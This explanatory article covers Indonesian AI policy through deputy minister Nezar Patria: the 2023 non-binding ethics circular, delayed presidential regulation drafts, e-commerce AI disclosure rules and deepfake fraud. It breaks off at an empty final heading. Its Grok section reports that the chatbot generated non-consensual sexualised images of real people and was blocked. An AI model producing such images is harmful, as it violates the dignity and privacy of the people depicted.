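# Nezar Patria on AI ethics and AI regulation in Indonesia

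## Who is Nezar Patria, and what did the 2023 circular on AI ethics do?

Nezar Patria is a former journalist who serves as deputy minister at Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi; until October 2024 the Ministry of Communication and Informatics, or Kominfo). Few Indonesian officials speak about artificial intelligence as often as he does. He comes from Sigli, in Aceh province. Filsafat UGM (2023), the news page of the philosophy faculty at Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta, outlines his career, in which he turned to technology policy late. He entered the faculty in 1990, joined the pro-democracy movement against President Suharto's New Order regime, graduated in 1997 and became a journalist at the end of 1998. He worked for the newsweekly *Tempo* until 2008, helped to found the news site VIVA.co.id, and chaired the Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI)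 from 2008 to 2011. Later he sat on the Press Council, which oversees journalistic ethics, and edited *The Jakarta Post*, an English-language daily. The faculty and Komdigi's *Profil Wakil Menteri Komunikasi dan Informatika* date that editorship from 2015 to 2020, but The Jakarta Post's *Jokowi appoints new communications minister* (2023) dates it from 2018 to 2020.

After the newspaper he became a director of the state postal service and then an aide to the minister for state-owned enterprises. On 17 July 2023 President Joko Widodo appointed him to the newly created post of deputy minister, and appointed a new minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, the same day. The president cited his experience in the media, according to ANTARA's *Deputy Minister Patria appointed for experience in media*, and hoped the two men would finish a stalled programme of mobile base stations. These accounts of the appointment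 do not mention AI. President Prabowo Subianto reappointed him in 2024, and he now serves under Meutya Hafid.

A deputy minister assists the minister and cannot issue rules in his own name. Budi Arie signed the 2023 AI circular, Meutya Hafid signed the ministry's 2025 licensing rule for AI firms, and a presidential regulation needs the president's signature. Nezar can run consultations, shape drafts and explain policy in public, but any date he gives for a new rule is a forecast, because other people have to sign it.

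### Circulars, regulations and laws

In Indonesia's legal hierarchy, the constitution ranks above the laws that parliament passes, followed by government regulations and then presidential regulations (*peraturan presiden*). A minister's regulations rank lower still, though they bind the businesses they cover. A circular (*surat edaran*) is an official letter by which the head of an institution passes on guidance. Ary Fitria Nandini, who drafts legislation in the ministry's legal bureau, explained in a written reply to a university student, *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, that Law No. 12 of 2011 leaves circulars out of the hierarchy and that they carry no sanctions. The ministry chose a circular for AI because it was quick, and because binding rules would have left a gap while they were being drafted.

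In the meantime, two existing laws were supposed to provide the binding rules. The Electronic Information and Transactions Law of 2008 (the ITE Law) is the general law on online conduct and content, including hacking, defamation and online fraud. Its Article 35 makes it a crime to fabricate electronic information so that it passes for authentic. The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 (the PDP Law) governs how organisations collect and use information about people. It also lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or other significant effects. Parliament passed both laws before chatbots and image generators came into wide use, and Nandini reports no plan to amend the ITE Law for AI.

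### From draft to signature

The ministry announced on 30 August 2023 that it was writing an ethical guideline for AI, according to Mondaq's *Draft Circular Letter on Ethical Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Nezar became the guideline's public face. In the ministry's magazine, Kominfo Next (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), he described talks with academics, civil society groups and the ministries that run public services, such as health and education. The main reference was UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. He also pointed to Singapore's voluntary framework, China's new rules on generative AI and the European Union's AI Act, which was then still in draft.

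On 27 November the ministry held a focus group and showed reporters a four-page draft. Nezar told them that it was "not legally binding but rather governs at a normative level", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia pursues local, softer approach to AI regulation* (2023). He was less sure of the existing laws than he later sounded. According to the ministry's magazine, he asked whether the ITE Law and the government regulation on electronic systems were an adequate response to the disruption AI was causing. He also told the focus group that Indonesia should start thinking about legally binding rules to protect users. Juwita (2023) reported in *Indonesia terapkan pendekatan lokal yang lebih lunak untuk regulasi AI* that outside experts questioned the "local" approach because Indonesia mostly consumes AI that others make.

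Budi Arie signed Circular No. 9 of 2023 on 19 December, 22 days after the focus group. The circular closely resembled the November draft, according to Hadi (2023) in *Indonesia's AI guideline toothless and ineffective, analysts say*. The clearest change was the addition of public and private operators of electronic systems. The draft had covered only one class of business, according to the law firm HBT's *Ethical Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Indonesia*.

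### Whom the circular addresses and what it contains

The original class of business consists of companies registered for AI-based programming, consulting and analysis under code 62015 of the KBLI, Indonesia's standard classification of business activities. An electronic system operator can be a government office with an online service or a private company with a website or an app. By HBT's reading, the circular concerns these operators when they do AI programming themselves. On that reading, it would not cover a shop that only subscribes to someone else's chatbot or a private person who makes a deepfake at home. Budi Arie also wanted foreign platforms that operate in Indonesia to follow it, and named Meta and Google, according to Djawanews' *Resmi, Kominfo Terbitkan Surat Edaran Etika Kecerdasan Buatan*.

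The circular defines AI very broadly. HBT translates the definition as a form of programming on a computer device that carries out precise data processing or analysis, which could describe much ordinary software. This breadth matters less than it would in a binding rule, because nobody has to argue over whether a borderline case is covered.

A 2021 ministerial regulation already required the 62015 companies to "prepare and implement internal company policy" on data and AI ethics, as the Jakarta law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners points out in *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The circular gave them the first official guidance on what such a policy should contain.

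The operative text has three parts: ethical values, how to put them into practice, and responsibilities. InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit, Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI* reproduces it in Indonesian. The nine values are, in summary:

1. Inclusivity: attention to equality, justice and peace when AI produces information or innovation for the common good.
2. Humanity: respect for human rights, social relations, religious belief and each person's opinions.
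3. Security: protection of users and their data, with users' rights put first so that nobody suffers harm.
4. Accessibility: no discrimination, and an equal right for every user to AI-based services.
5. Transparency: openness about the data behind a system, to prevent its misuse. Companies "can" give entitled users access to information on how they manage data.
6. Credibility and accountability: information from AI must be trustworthy, and someone must be able to answer for it, when it goes out to the public.
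7. Personal data protection, in line with existing law.
8. Sustainable development and environment: careful thought about effects on people, nature and other living things.
9. Intellectual property, again in line with existing law.

Haryanto (2024), in *Clear and timely regulation key to Indonesia's AI ecosystem*, found the circular's list in line with international principles such as UNESCO's. Its wording is uneven, however, and describes inclusivity, humanity and security only as things that AI work "needs to pay attention to". It uses firmer verbs for credibility, personal data and intellectual property, but the entries on the last two only restate duties that companies already had. The text is weakest on transparency, where existing law offers the least.

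The circular's guidance on practice is mostly general. AI work should follow a company's own code of ethics, support human activity and protect privacy, and developers should help educate the public. Government, operators and users share supervision, but the text doesn't specify an office to carry it out or a procedure for complaints.

Under the circular, companies should protect the public, especially where data is concerned. They should also prevent racism and other harmful conduct, and plan for risks and crises. Developers should provide information about their technology to prevent harm to users, the ministry or the public.

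In the text InfoKomputer printed, companies must ensure that AI does not make policies or decisions that concern humanity. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners and HBT both translate this as a bar on AI as the *sole* determinant, but the printed Indonesian has no word for "sole". Without that word, a hospital that let software rank patients for treatment might be in breach even if a doctor could overrule the ranking, whereas with it, a doctor's signature would probably be enough. Lawyers would have disputed the word if the circular had been binding.

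### An image generator as an example

A small company in Jakarta that builds and sells a text-to-image service would fall under code 62015 because it programs its own AI. It would also be a private system operator because it runs a website for paying customers.

To follow the circular, the company would write an ethics policy based on the nine values. It would check its training pictures against copyright law and, because many of them show recognisable people, data protection law. It would secure what customers type and upload, test whether the generator produces racist images, and publish enough about the technology for users and the ministry to see the risks. The circular's transparency value concerns data and does not mention labelling images as AI-made. Nezar spoke of transparency more broadly at a conference in Semarang on 23 November 2023, where he said that AI, especially generative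 AI, must be transparent, Kominfo Next reported.

If the company does none of this, the circular provides no fine, no order and no deadline. What follows depends on which other rule the company has broken:

- If it has no ethics policy at all, it fails the licensing standard for its business code, and the ministry supervises those licences.
- If it scraped portraits unlawfully, the PDP Law applies.
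- If a customer uses the service to forge a photograph of a politician and passes it off as real, the customer may have committed a crime under the ITE Law. The company's own liability is much less clear.
- If the pictures are harmless and merely carry no label, neither law has anything to punish.

That last gap has narrowed for online sales. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm that tracks AI rules, lists a Ministry of Trade regulation, in force since 8 June 2026, that requires online sellers to tell consumers when they use AI to generate or promote goods and services. A shop that uses the company's pictures in its listings would now have to consider whether to label them.

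The ministry may also be able to enforce the circular through the ITE Law. Parliament's second amendment of that law, Republic of Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 1 Tahun 2024* (2024), added Article 40A, which makes the government responsible for a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem. To that end, the government can order system operators to adjust their systems, and they must comply. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners write that a senior ministry official saw this as an option against companies that disregard the AI ethics requirements. They add that the drafters deliberately kept the wording broad. Using the article this way would let the ministry enforce a voluntary text at its discretion, which is hard to reconcile with the label "non-binding". But the firm reports an official's view of the power and gives no case of its use.

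### The argument for "soft regulation"

Nezar has defended the circular in much the same way since December 2023. He argued then that Indonesia was still exploring what AI could do, so the circular would serve as a "normative reference" for developers while the ITE and PDP Laws supplied the stricter rules, The Jakarta Post reported. At a forum in Jakarta on 19 January 2024, he said many people were asking the ministry what use the circular was. He called it "soft regulation", a guide for now and a base for higher-level rules later, according to InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Sebut Surat Edaran Tata Kelola AI Jadi Pelengkap UU ITE-PDP* (2024).

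He then said that judges in cases involving misuse of AI could consider the circular alongside the ITE Law, the PDP Law and copyright law. Following the circular's ethical values would "blunt the judge's hammer", while flouting them would count against a defendant. This is the most interesting part of his case because it would give companies a selfish reason to comply, but it is also the least well supported. A judge may well see a serious ethics policy as a sign of care, but the circular is outside the legal hierarchy and cannot oblige any judge to do so, and Nezar cited no ruling to support his claim.

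At the same forum, Wahyudi Djafar, director of the human rights organisation ELSAM, called the circular an important lesson for Indonesia and a possible safeguard for citizens. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners thought ethical guidelines were appropriate "for now" because they offered principles without curbing a young industry. The analysts in Hadi's report, however, called the text toothless and wanted the government to work on critical infrastructure legislation such as the cybersecurity bill. Other experts defended the circular as a crucial step towards binding rules.

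Nezar's argument depends largely on whether the two laws cover the harms that the circular leaves unpunished, and they do cover some of the worst. Forged recordings, online fraud and the misuse of personal data were offences before anyone used AI to commit them, and using AI is no defence against a fraud charge. His argument is sound for deliberate wrongdoing by an identifiable person.

It is much weaker where nobody meant any harm. The ITE Law's criminal offences require intent, so a health chatbot that invents a dosage will usually fall outside them, even though the circular's sixth value is that information from AI must be trustworthy. The PDP Law offers only limited protection against unfair treatment by software. A rejected loan applicant can use it to object to a fully automated decision, but this helps only that applicant, after the decision, and does not make the lender test the system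 for bias beforehand. Sianturi, Rasyid and Setiawan, at Gadjah Mada University, similarly conclude that the circular and the later guidance for banks both fall short of the comprehensive rules they think are needed to ensure accountability for algorithms.

Assegaf Hamzah & Partners identify three copyright questions that Indonesian rules do not clearly answer: whether developers may train AI on other people's works, who counts as the author of what the AI produces, and who owns it. The circular's ninth value refers companies to existing law, which did not resolve these questions.

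Enforcement is also a problem, even for harms that the PDP Law plainly covers. The law relies on a data protection authority, but *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Deradjat, Timur and colleagues, 2025) described that authority as not yet established, more than two years after the law passed.

So the two laws deal reasonably well with criminals who use AI, but poorly with companies that are careless with it. The circular was mainly about carelessness, and the licensing standard was the only means of enforcing it there. The ministry's own legal bureau does not dispute this. Nandini describes the circular as a temporary guide that cannot replace binding legislation, which Budi Arie had promised at the launch.

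The licensing standard has since become stricter. In October 2025 Meutya Hafid signed Komdigi's *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Digital Nomor 15 Tahun 2025* (2025), which replaced the 2021 regulation. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires companies with code 62015 to have internal policies on data and AI ethics, employ people with the right skills and report to the ministry every year on data management, security and governance. The circular remains non-binding. An AI programming firm that writes an ethics policy today does so because its licence requires one, and at most uses the circular to decide what the policy should contain.

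### The 80 percent claim

In February 2025, Nezar told the Tech & Telco Summit by video link that around 80 percent of companies that use AI had "a kind of ethical guidelines in AI development", which he called an improvement. *Indonesia advocates for ethical AI* (2025), a report by the state news agency ANTARA, dates the remark to Friday 20 February, although the 20th was a Thursday.

ANTARA cites no survey or sample for the number and gives no earlier figure to measure the improvement against. It also doesn't connect the number with the circular, and it is unclear whether he meant companies in Indonesia or worldwide. "A kind of" guideline could mean anything from a tested procedure to a paragraph on a website.

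Even if the figure is correct and describes Indonesia, it would show very little about the circular's effect. AI programming firms had been required to write ethics policies since 2021, and foreign companies often bring a policy from head office. Crediting the circular would require knowing the share of companies with guidelines before and after December 2023, ideally both for firms it covers and for firms it doesn't. Such data would be hard to find because, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), Indonesian companies in general have no duty to report on their use of AI. The annual reports that AI programming firms must now submit to the ministry could supply part of the answer, but only for those firms and only from late 2025 onwards.

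## Why has binding AI regulation taken so long, and what would it require?

When Budi Arie Setiadi presented the circular on 22 December 2023, he called it a bridge to a more comprehensive law. According to *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding*, an article on the Indonesian news site VOI, he told reporters that the ministry was already drafting binding rules and would take them to the House of Representatives after the coming election. Nearly three years later, Indonesia has no such law. The ministry later decided to put a presidential regulation first, but by 5 December 2026 there was no report that President Prabowo had signed it.

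### A deadline that kept moving

The ministry announced the presidential regulation on 16 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Indonesia* (2026). Nezar said that a national AI roadmap and a set of AI rules would apply to all government institutions (VOI, *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations*). The roadmap would guide ministries as they adopt AI, and the rules would cover ethics and safety. There are two drafts, though officials have since sometimes spoken of a single presidential regulation.

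The target dates then slipped:

- On 7 August 2025 Nezar said that both drafts were complete and that he hoped to finish the process by the end of September. Seven working groups had held about 21 meetings in six weeks, some with more than 300 people, according to VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed* (2025).
- By mid-September the target was the end of the year, as reported in The Jakarta Post's *AI regulations slated for this year amid talent investment shortage* (2025).
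- In October Meutya Hafid postponed the roadmap to early 2026. The ministry had first planned it for mid-2025, wrote Juwita (2025), in *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*.
- On 14 January 2026 early 2026 was still the target for both texts, according to RRI's *Indonesia Moves Toward National AI Regulation* (2026). The best-known draft of the ethics regulation bears the date 27 January.
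- In March the ministry's secretary general, Ismail, said that the government was still drafting, according to Batam News Asia's *Indonesia prepares AI presidential regulation to balance innovation and accountability* (2026). In April Antara reported that the government expected to issue the roadmap "in the near future".
- In late June the ministry had sent both drafts to the State Secretariat, the office that prepares documents for the president, wrote Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*.
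- On 28 July Nezar said that the ministries had finished their review and that the draft was awaiting the president's approval, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026).
- On 30 October the government was still "formulating" the roadmap and the ethics guidelines, in the words of Antara's *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026).

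The October wording is Antara's, so it may be loose phrasing rather than a sign that work had restarted. But on 12 November a CNN Indonesia headline still described the ministry as "preparing" regulation, this time against attacks by AI agents (*Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi*, 2026). On 2 December Nezar proposed further steps on regulation and copyright to help the news media survive (Santosa, 2026, *Wamenkomdigi Usulkan 4 Langkah Strategis Jaga Keberlanjutan Media di Era AI*).

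The drafts seem to have reached the State Secretariat twice. Meutya said in October 2025 that the August draft was already there and that the Law Ministry was checking it against other legislation. Eight months later her ministry was submitting drafts to the same office. The ethics text is dated January, which suggests that the ministry rewrote it in between.

*Consolidation Without Completion* (2026), by Noer and Putra, fellows at Gadjah Mada University's Center for Digital Society, attributes the delay to long coordination between ministries and consultation with outside groups. It adds that several provisions cover areas that other ministries traditionally regulate, which would give those ministries a reason to object. Juwita also reported pressure from American technology companies in June 2026. That pressure may have delayed the signature since then, but it would not by itself explain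 the deadlines missed in 2025. The end-of-September target was never realistic, because on 7 August Nezar allowed less than eight weeks for the remaining steps: public consultation, the State Secretariat and the Law Ministry's review.

### The draft of 27 January 2026

The ethics draft applies to government bodies, to users and to companies that supply data for AI or develop, provide or operate it. A legal commentary on Mondaq goes through the draft article by article. Articles 6 and 7 sort uses of AI into three levels of risk, and an appendix gives examples.

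| Level | Test | What falls under it |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Threatens users' safety and human rights | Live face recognition that tracks people in public without a legal basis; public social scoring that decides access to services |
| High | Uses sensitive personal data, or may significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services | Health, biometric, genetic, criminal, children's and financial data; uses in employment, education, policing and lending |
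| Low | Poses little or no threat to rights or public safety | Chatbots that give office hours or explain how to apply for a permit; ordinary product recommendations in online shops |

The face recognition example covers only use "without a legal basis". It would presumably not apply to a police force that had a regulation allowing its cameras, no matter how many people they tracked.

Article 9 requires ministries, other institutions and companies to monitor how they apply AI ethics. They may do this through self-assessment of matters such as bias, privacy and responsibility for decisions. The article also provides for incident reporting, in which a ministry receives complaints and can pass them to the company concerned. Ministries would also report regularly on their own sectors. A shared monitoring system would support these measures, but the draft gives no technical details.

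It isn't clear whether the self-assessment is mandatory. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, writing for an Indonesian law firm about the 2025 version, say it is, with periodic reports to the relevant ministry. Mondaq's account of the January version uses the word "may". Either the ministry softened the requirement or the lawyers read similar wording differently.

Article 10 exempts sensitive defence and security uses, as well as non-commercial research and testing, from monitoring as long as they comply with other laws. Article 11 gives ministries and companies up to two years after the regulation takes effect to prepare. Article 13 allows the ministry to set up a National AI Ethics Forum. The draft does not create a full system of licences or sanctions.

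### A bank's credit score under the draft

Suppose a bank in Surabaya uses software to score loan applicants from their income, account history and past repayments. The system would count as high-risk both because it uses personal financial data and because it affects access to finance. A chatbot that tells customers the bank's branch opening hours would be low-risk.

The bank itself would assess the scoring system. It might test whether the software rejects women more often than men with the same repayment record, name a manager responsible for its decisions, and check how it stores applicants' data. The Mondaq commentary also recommends human oversight, an audit trail and explanations of decisions, but this list is the lawyers' advice on good governance and does not come from the draft. A ministry or regulator that received a complaint could forward it to the bank, and the financial regulator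 would report on the whole sector.

If the bank skipped the assessment, the draft would give nobody clear power to fine the bank or switch off the software. A rejected applicant would be left with the PDP Law's right to object, which covers only fully automated decisions.

The example also reveals a drafting problem, because the appendix describes unacceptable social scoring as combining certain personal data to determine access to services or facilities. The draft's list of such data includes financial data, and a loan is a service. Only the word "public" seems to separate a forbidden social score from an ordinary credit score, so banks would want the final text to define that word.

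### The two principles of August 2026

On 6 August Nezar told a conference that the regulation was based on two principles, human-centred AI and risk-based regulation. *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* (Kurniawan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the speech.

Nezar used the term human-centred AI to mean that systems should support human judgment and not replace it, especially in decisions with serious consequences. People would have to oversee systems that affect the public, and the algorithms would have to be explainable and auditable. Developers would also have to consider Indonesia's social and cultural context.

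Under the risk-based principle, duties would grow with the possible harm. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess risks from the design stage onward, disclose information about their models, notify users and label AI-generated content. Health care and financial services would get extra safeguards. He said that "one-size-fits-all regulation crushes innovation for low-risk AI" and protects people too little from high-risk systems.

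The three risk levels and the concern for sensitive sectors match the January draft, but much of the rest goes further. Mondaq's account of the articles includes no duty to make algorithms explainable, publish information about models, notify users or label content. Nezar also presented the regulation as a response to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement, whereas Noer and Putra warned in July that the drafts dated from 2025 and risked leaving a gap on agents. Under his version, the Surabaya bank would have to tell applicants that software had scored them and be able to explain the score.

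In July 2025, Nezar said the regulation would list dos and don'ts for individual sectors and include a sandbox, a supervised trial before wider use, according to VOI's *Government Prepares AI Presidential Decree, What Will Be Regulated?*. Mondaq's account of the January text mentions neither, and Meutya had already said that detailed enforcement would come through sector rules. The ministry may have added both between January and July, or Nezar may have been describing what later sector rules would contain.

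### Nezar's case for patience

Nezar argues that AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. VOI's *Nezar Patria* reports him as saying that the technology was still developing in health, education, transport and finance, and that the government should be neither lazy nor reactive. The government would settle general principles first and apply them sector by sector later. In September 2026 he gave the same reason for limiting the roadmap to 2026 to 2029. *AI Berkembang Kian Cepat* (Prayoga, 2026) reports him as saying that a ten-year plan might prevent quick changes to regulation. In October he told Antara that the government had to map developments comprehensively first, so that its approach would not become "overly burdensome".

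He sounded more urgent in June 2026, when he said that an ethical approach to AI was no longer voluntary, as it had been in the technology's early stages. This is a paraphrase from a machine-translated VOI article, so the wording may not closely match his. But he also said that transparency, accountability and safety "must be present" in developing an AI product, and called for humans to stay involved in important decisions.

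These positions are compatible as policy, because a government can make a few general duties compulsory and leave the details to rules that it revises often. But the remark was premature as a description of Indonesian law in June 2026, when the circular was still voluntary and the regulation had not been signed. Licensed AI programming firms and online businesses had some binding duties specific to AI, but most other companies that used AI did not.

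His point about speed also supports flexible rules more than it supports late ones. A president can amend his own regulation without going through parliament, so an early text that proved wrong would be fairly easy to fix. Noer and Putra suggest a compulsory review every two or three years to catch such problems. The case for mapping developments first was much stronger in 2023 than in October 2026, more than a year after the ministry had finished a draft.

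The delay also uses up the period the plans are meant to cover. Almost one of the roadmap's four years has passed. If Prabowo signed the ethics regulation in January 2027 and it took effect immediately, the two years of preparation would run until January 2029.

### Calls for speed and the argument over sanctions

*Slow regulation raises concerns over Indonesia's AI push* (Suhenda, 2025) reports that experts complained in July 2025 that the government was developing AI quickly but was slow to protect its users. The government's plans support the complaint. In October 2025 Meutya advised institutions not to use AI until they had internal rules for it. Yet a government white paper seen by The Jakarta Post listed eight "quick win" AI projects, including one to monitor the free school meals programme. Noer and Putra write that the government also intends to use AI to decide which poor households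 qualify for cash transfers. They point to Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system sent false debt notices to welfare recipients. Indonesia's cash transfer system would almost certainly be high-risk under the January draft, but no signed regulation yet requires anyone to treat it that way.

Critics disagree more about penalties. Heru Sutadi, who heads the Indonesian ICT Institute, told Juwita in 2025 that the government could punish misuse of AI only under existing laws, and that Indonesia should ideally have a dedicated AI law. He also warned that the PDP Law's lack of implementing rules could delay enforcement. Hammam Riza chairs KORIKA (also spelled CORIKA), an AI research and industry body that had an important role in preparing the regulation. He took the opposite view of new sanctions, saying the government should first make fuller use of its existing rules and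 not hurry into "hard law" that might burden innovation, according to VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* (2025).

Noer and Putra make a more practical case for a soft approach. Regulators are still learning to supervise AI, and much of the technology comes from foreign companies that Indonesian authorities struggle to reach. A strict regime could therefore be unenforceable. This is a reasonable objection to copying the European Union's system of fines, but it is less persuasive against modest penalties for a domestic bank that already answers to a financial regulator.

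Juwita said there were no penalties because only laws can impose legal sanctions. That is broadly right for criminal penalties, but ministers can impose administrative ones where higher rules allow it, and one minister has just done so for AI.

### The Ministry of Trade's AI rules

The duty to tell online shoppers about AI took effect on 8 June 2026 under the Ministry of Trade's Regulation No. 19 of 2026 on electronic commerce, which Trade Minister Budi Santoso signed, Antara reported. The duty covers AI recommendations as well as goods and services, and information AI presents must be accurate and verifiable. Platforms need internal controls proportionate to the risk and a channel for complaints about AI output, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *An Overhaul in Indonesian E-Commerce Regulations*.

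The rule does not yet set a format for the disclosure, so a shop can't be sure whether a small icon is enough. DFDL's *Indonesia*, another law firm's briefing, explains that up to three written warnings can precede heavier sanctions, including blacklisting, temporary blocking and the loss of a business licence.

The Ministry of Trade had an easier task because it was replacing its own 2023 regulation, under an existing government regulation on electronic commerce, and did not need a text that suited every ministry. But online sellers now face a labelling duty backed by sanctions, while Nezar's ministry is waiting for the president to sign a broader regulation that has neither a clear labelling duty nor a full set of penalties.

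### Who should be able to report an AI incident?

Komdigi has meanwhile begun drafting the rules that would implement the unsigned ethics regulation. In September 2026 civil society groups responded with detailed amendments on incident reporting, written for the digital rights group SAFEnet with contributors from several other organisations. *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (Ramzy M., 2026) sets out these amendments and cites a monitoring project that has recorded 123 incidents with signs of AI involvement in Indonesia since 2022, affecting 162 people.

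The main disagreement is about who may complain. The ministry's wording gives that right to "users", meaning people who use an AI system directly or through a service based on it. A loan applicant who fills in a paper form at the Surabaya bank might not qualify, because the bank's staff operate the software. The groups would let organisations complain, along with anyone affected directly or indirectly by an AI system.

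They also want companies to acknowledge a report within 24 hours, give a substantive answer within ten working days and resolve the matter within 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more. Companies would have to notify the ministry of a serious incident, such as a death or widespread disruption of public services, within 72 hours of learning of it. AI output could not be the sole basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. The rejected applicant could ask for a human review and would receive a written answer with reasons within 14 days. If a report proved justified, the company would have 90 days to correct the problem, and people harmed could still sue.

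These proposals would fill the largest gap in the January draft, which lets a ministry forward a complaint but, according to Mondaq, sets no deadline for answering it. One proposal looks too broad. The groups want companies to keep records of every system's inputs and outputs for at least five years, even for low-risk uses. The EU article they cite as a model covers high-risk systems and sets a minimum of six months. Storing five years of conversations with a chatbot that gives opening hours would be costly and would create a new collection of personal data to protect.

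### The AI law comes last

AI-specific legal penalties would probably require an act of parliament, which Budi Arie promised in 2023. Nezar said in July 2026 that the government would draft a comprehensive AI law after the presidential regulation and align it with the PDP Law, the ITE Law and planned cybersecurity legislation.

Parliament may not wait for that sequence. Putra (2026) reported in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* on 17 November 2026 that Commission I of the House of Representatives had proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme, the list of bills parliament plans to take up that year. The commission's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, said Indonesia still had no such rules and was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore. The comparison with Singapore is debatable because the framework Nezar pointed to in 2023 was voluntary.

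The commission left the House's legislation body to decide how urgent the bill was, partly because the commission was still working on bills about cybersecurity and broadcasting. Bob Hasan, who chairs the legislation body, was open to putting the bill on the short-term list if it had an academic paper, the study that sets out a bill's reasons and legal basis. Without one, he said, it would go on the medium-term list.

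## Which harms from AI does he warn about, and what does he propose?

Nezar's warnings have shifted from AI-generated fakes to AI that can take actions, while the binding rules have waited for a signature. In December 2023, two weeks before Budi Arie signed the circular, Nezar said deepfakes contributed greatly to "information disorder", VOI reported. In late 2025 and early 2026 he spoke often about AI's effect on the news business. By August 2026 he was warning about AI agents.

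### Fraud with a familiar face

On 31 January 2026 Nezar opened a cybersecurity workshop in Bantul, near Yogyakarta, by describing how AI had changed digital crime. VOI's *AI Changes Digital Crime Patterns, Accounts and Identities of Citizens are Threatened* (2026) reports that he called deepfake fraud "very personal". The criminal copies the face or voice of someone the victim knows, so the victim believes the request. He also warned of "zero-click" attacks, in which merely receiving a message activates malware, and of automated tools that scan millions of systems for valuable targets.

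In June he blamed the spread of these scams partly on low public awareness of AI (Nugraha, 2026, *Deputy Minister of Communication and Digital Affairs Cautions Deepfake Digital Fraud*). But awareness can only help so much if, as he also said, the fakes imitate people seamlessly. A mother who hears her son's voice asking for money can't be expected to detect the forgery by ear, but she can hang up and call the number she already has for him.

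The ministry's fraud figures are a poor guide to how much of this fraud AI causes. On 7 August 2025 Nezar said that the ministry had recorded 1.5 million reports of digital fraud by the start of that year. VOI's *Komdigi Affirms The Importance Of The Role Of AI* (2025) also gives losses of Rp476 billion for November 2024 to January 2025, without specifying who counted them or whether they are an estimate or the sums victims reported. The figures cover digital crime in general, so a fake online shop that used no AI would presumably count.

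On another occasion in 2025, he cited losses of Rp700 billion from fraud that used AI, according to VOI's *Deepfake Losses Reach IDR 700 Billion* (2025). That is more than the three-month total for all digital crime, so it must cover a longer period or come from a different count.

He has also cited a figure from the detection company Sensity AI that deepfakes increased 550 percent over five years, and he thinks the real number is higher. Without a starting number, the percentage doesn't show how common deepfakes are.

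His proposals against fakes have changed over time. Antara News' *Govt urges digital platforms to provide feature to detect AI content* reports that in September 2025 he asked social media platforms for a free feature that would let anyone check whether AI had made a piece of content. That would help with a suspicious video in a feed, but would do little about a live phone call. MLex's *Indonesia advances cybersecurity bill, data protection implementing rules* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government was developing AI-based threat detection and anti-scam infrastructure, and wanted companies and the authorities to share more intelligence about threats.

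In April 2026 he placed more responsibility on developers. Speaking at Gadjah Mada University, he gave the manipulation of other people's photographs as an example of what happens when people use AI without ethical guidance. He proposed "ethics by design", meaning that developers should decide before release whether their product ought to generate certain kinds of content, and build in safeguards. "We are not restricting innovation", he added, as quoted in Republika's *Deputy Minister Urges Ethical AI Development* (2026).

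The idea is practical for photographs. Photo-editing software can block requests to undress a recognisable person before there is a victim. But Nezar's examples of content to think about were pornography and "religious sentiment", and the second is much harder to turn into a rule because it could include both a forged sermon meant to start a riot and a cartoon that mocks a cleric.

### The Grok block

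Indonesia had just dealt with an AI system that lacked such safeguards. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The ministry blocked Grok on 10 January. Meutya Hafid called such deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity and summoned X to explain, according to VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*.

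Her legal basis was Ministerial Regulation No. 5 of 2020, not the AI circular. Article 9 of the regulation requires private system operators to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content. The word "facilitate" is probably why this rule about content also applies to a tool that makes it.

Ashri (2026), in *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia*, reported that two days after the block, Grok still answered questions for the newspaper *Kompas* through its website and X, although only paying X subscribers could freely make and edit images. Two experts told Ashri they supported the block but thought it insufficient. Adila Alfa Krisnadhi, who heads the undergraduate AI programme at the University of Indonesia, wanted the government to press Grok for technical safeguards but doubted that Musk's company was willing. Septiaji Eko Nugroho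 of the anti-hoax group Mafindo pointed to 19 other apps that could produce sexual content and said the ministry should block those too. Musk called the blocking an attempt at censorship.

On 26 January Meutya told parliament that Grok was still blocked. By 1 February the ministry had begun to restore access conditionally, after X Corp promised in writing to strengthen technical safeguards, limit some features and tighten enforcement. Alexander Sabar, the ministry's director general for digital space monitoring, said the ministry would verify these measures and could block Grok again, according to Antara News' *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

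Press reports of the episode quote Meutya and Sabar, not Nezar. He spoke in Bantul the day before Antara reported Grok's return, but VOI's account of the speech does not mention the chatbot. He came closest to the subject in April, when he spoke about manipulated photographs and pornography, but Republika's report of those remarks doesn't name Grok either.

### Who decides what comes down?

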